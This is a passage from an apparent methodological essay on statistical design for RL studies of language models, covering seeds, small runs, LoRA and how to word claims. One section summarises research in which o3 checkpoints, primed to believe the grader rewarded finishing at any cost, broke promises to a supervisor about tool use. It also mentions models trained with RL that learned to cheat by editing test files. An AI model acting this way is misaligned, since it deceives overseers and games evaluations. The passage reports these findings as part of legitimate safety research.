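| Shorter runs | The effect appears before training stops and doesn't reverse later | Continue a few runs from each arm to full length |
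| Released checkpoints | The developers' recipes differ only in the factor under study | Reproduce one checkpoint and measure it |

Small runs can be a good guide to the scores of larger ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used them systematically to predict how well RL recipes would perform at larger scale. But two models with the same score can differ internally, so this only indirectly supports using small models to study features. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains that small runs alone, however many a team trains, can't show whether a result carries over to larger ones.

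The settings of the small runs also matter. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and Lyu, 2025) examines the small runs that developers use to choose pretraining data. Using identical settings for every dataset can mislead, because developers tune the settings for each dataset at full scale. Lowering the learning rate in the small runs made their results agree much better with those of tuned large runs across 23 data recipes.

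A study of internal changes can't simply use that remedy, because the learning rate can reverse the direction of the change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained LoRA matrices that could change each weight matrix along 16 independent directions. They measured the effective rank, which is 16 if all the directions are equally strong and close to 1 if one dominates. Under GRPO, the effective rank fell at all four learning rates they tried. Under supervised fine-tuning, it fell at the lowest and highest rates but rose at intermediate ones. A team that compared the two methods only at the lowest rate would have missed this difference. Small runs should therefore cover at least two learning rates.

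The evidence for LoRA also consists mostly of scores. In *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in RL on mathematics problems, even with a single direction per matrix. It needed a learning rate about ten times higher and worked best when applied to all layers. The researchers had expected LoRA to match full fine-tuning because a reward gives very little information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provides about 320,000 bits if each answer contributes one bit, while the smallest LoRA for their eight-billion-parameter model has about three million parameters.

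LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same score with different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. Verma found that LoRA changed the weights about seven times less, relative to their size, and left the embedding and output layers unchanged. But Verma compared a 32-billion-parameter model after 100 steps with a 14-billion-parameter model after 200, so model size and training length may explain part of the difference. The way LoRA is initialized can also affect a measurement. Liu and colleagues found that the output-side directions of each weight matrix turned more when one of LoRA's two added matrices started at zero, and the input-side directions turned more when the other did. LoRA is a reasonable substitute if developers will also use it in practice, but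 the team needs some full fine-tuning runs to support a claim about full fine-tuning.

A short run may end before a measure changes direction. In the work by Liu and colleagues, effective rank under supervised fine-tuning began to rise only after about 25 steps, so runs stopped at step 20 would have missed the rise. In *Spurious Rewards*, the use of Python code also changed direction during training. Plotting the measure against training steps in the six pilot runs would show whether it has settled by the proposed stopping point.

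Released checkpoints work well as starting models and for developing a measure, but they are much weaker as arms of an experiment, as the activation-intensity comparison showed. Developers also rarely release repeated runs.

If the 36 main runs use one of these savings, the six held-back runs are well suited to a full-size check, with three runs for each reward on one base model. The noise may be different at full size, so the team has to estimate it from these six runs alone. If the effect and the noise are the same as in the small runs, the check will reach significance only a little over half the time. It could reveal a large reversal of the effect, but a non-significant result wouldn't show that the effect had disappeared.

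### When there is only one run

Some RL runs take so much compute that not even the largest developers repeat them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared four checkpoints from one such run of OpenAI's o3 model, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether the model increasingly did what it believed was rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores answers during training. They measured behaviour rather than activations, but the design raises the same questions as a study of features.

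The team fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that they needed to finish a programming task. With copies of the late checkpoint, the first broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%, a gap of 78 points. With copies of the early checkpoint, the first broke it 40% of the time and the second 24%, a gap of 16 points.

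With about 300 attempts per copy, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so sampling noise can't explain a rise of 62 points. The standard error doesn't cover variation between repeated fine-tunings or RL runs. A larger set of tests partly makes up for the lack of repeated fine-tunings. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies on documents about three harmless coding-style choices, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. On average, the model sided more with the grader as RL training went on, while results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little.

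Those flat comparisons show that the model didn't start to favour authorities in general. They are weaker evidence against the idea that later checkpoints absorb the documents better. If the model had always favoured the grader somewhat, better absorption would widen the grader's lead but hardly affect a comparison between two authorities that the model treats alike. Højmark and colleagues tested this and several other explanations separately and found that none adequately explained the rise.

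This is good evidence that the training between the early and late checkpoints made this model more sensitive to its grader, but it doesn't show which factor was responsible. As the run continued, the model received more updates, saw more problems and became more capable. Any of these could have contributed, as could the kind of tasks or flaws in the grading. The team acknowledges that the trend comes from one run and that other setups could give different results.

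Smaller runs could help separate these causes. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on programming tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The study compared each model with itself before this training, so the rise could come from RL on programming in general or from the opportunity to cheat. Repeating the training with locked test files would distinguish the two. Using a small open model would allow several seeds in each arm.

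A developer who has saved an early checkpoint can also branch from it, continuing several short runs with the original training setup and several with one part of it changed. The branches share all the earlier training, so each takes only a fraction of the compute of a full run. They can show what the changed part does from that point on, but not how much the outcome depends on random variation before the split.

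In the effective-rank study, Liu and colleagues narrowed down a cause with a series of small runs that moved from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO in steps. They first replaced the reference solutions with the model's own correct answers, then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's weight in training, and finally switched to full GRPO. The contrast appeared when they subtracted the average, across eight models from two families, so they attribute it to the subtraction rather than to the source of the answers or to training on newly generated ones.

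Even this step changed more than one thing. Subtracting the group's average changes the weight of wrong answers from zero to negative, so the model learns to avoid them instead of not learning from them at all. It also lowers the weight of correct answers. Another arm could train on only the correct answers, with their weight lowered by the same amount. If the effective rank still fell at intermediate learning rates, learning from wrong answers wouldn't be necessary for the effect.

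### Whether one seed is ever enough

Verma argues that a single seed is defensible if measurements within the trial show that the result can't vary much. The example is EAGLE-3, which speeds up text generation by having a small network propose several tokens for the main model to accept or reject. Verma measured the number of tokens accepted at a time, which had a standard deviation of only 0.082 between prompts. The result varied by 1.6 percentage points across sampling temperatures. From these figures, Verma estimated the uncertainty at about 2 points either way without running a second seed. Verma doesn't extend the argument to a 2-point gain in accuracy from RL, or to any claim that a method is stable across runs.

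The objection is pseudoreplication, because measurements within a trial can't show how much another training run would differ. Verma's argument still works for EAGLE-3 because the claim is about one finished system, so prompts are the right replicates. A claim that the training method reliably produces such systems would need more training runs.

One of Verma's results shows how easy it is to confuse the two claims. After full fine-tuning with RL on mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a competition test fell from 0.458 to 0.222, a difference of about ten standard errors. Those standard errors come from evaluation seeds, and each score is an average for a single checkpoint. The result leaves little doubt that this checkpoint got worse, but it can't show how often full fine-tuning would have this effect.

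A single run can support a claim about training if repeated runs provide the noise estimate. Suppose a team has six ordinary runs and can afford only one with a changed reward. The new run differs significantly from the six at the 5% level if it is more than about 2.8 standard deviations from their average, using the standard deviation of the six. For the drift measure, that distance is 5.6. This test assumes that the changed reward doesn't make training noisier and that the training recipes are otherwise the same.

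### Stating the scope of a result

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) is unusually clear about which conclusions its runs can support. Nagar and Tan used GRPO to train three small models to play noughts and crosses, then examined how the models represented the board. The base model already had perfectly readable information about whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. Information about strategy became no easier to read after training. The main change was in which information dominated the middle layers.

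They limit these findings to instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on this one game. They add that the pattern holds across two model families, "varying data composition and initialisation rather than the training seed", which tells readers that replication across training seeds is missing. The agreement is still useful, because a pattern that depended on a lucky run would probably not have appeared again with different data and starting points. If the results had disagreed, nobody could have told whether the data, the starting point or chance was responsible.

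Some of the paper's claims need a narrower scope than others. The findings about what is readable held in all three models, but Nagar and Tan report the change in the dominant information only for the model where it was clearest. They also conclude that RL "neither adds nor removes concept information" without repeating the limits on model size and task. Readers often see only the abstract and conclusion, so the scope belongs there too.

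### Matching the wording to the design

| Wording | Design that supports it | Variation to judge it against |
|---|---|---|
| "This model differs after RL" | One run, measured before and after training | Measurement error |
| "The change grew during this run" | Several checkpoints of one run, all measured in the same way | Measurement error |
| "This recipe produces the change in this base model" | Several seeds of one recipe, each compared with the base model | Seeds |
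| "The change depends on the reward in this model" | Two rewards on one base model, several seeds each, everything else equal | Seeds |
| "The penalty weakens the reward's effect in this model" | All combinations of reward and penalty, with a test of the interaction | Seeds |
| "The reward causes the change in these three models, on average" | Both rewards on all three, several seeds each | Seeds |
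| "The reward causes the change across models" | Both rewards on many base models from different developers | Differences in the effect between base models |

"Depends on the reward" also needs a named alternative, such as a random reward. Whatever the wording, a report should include:

- **Every run,** including those that failed or that the team stopped early, with its value on the main measure.
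- **What each seed controlled,** such as data order, sampled answers, new weights or the analysis, and what it left to vary, such as the hardware.
- **The error term** for each claim, with the number of runs or base models behind it.
- **The measures and comparisons fixed in advance,** with the date, and a label on anything the team chose after seeing results.
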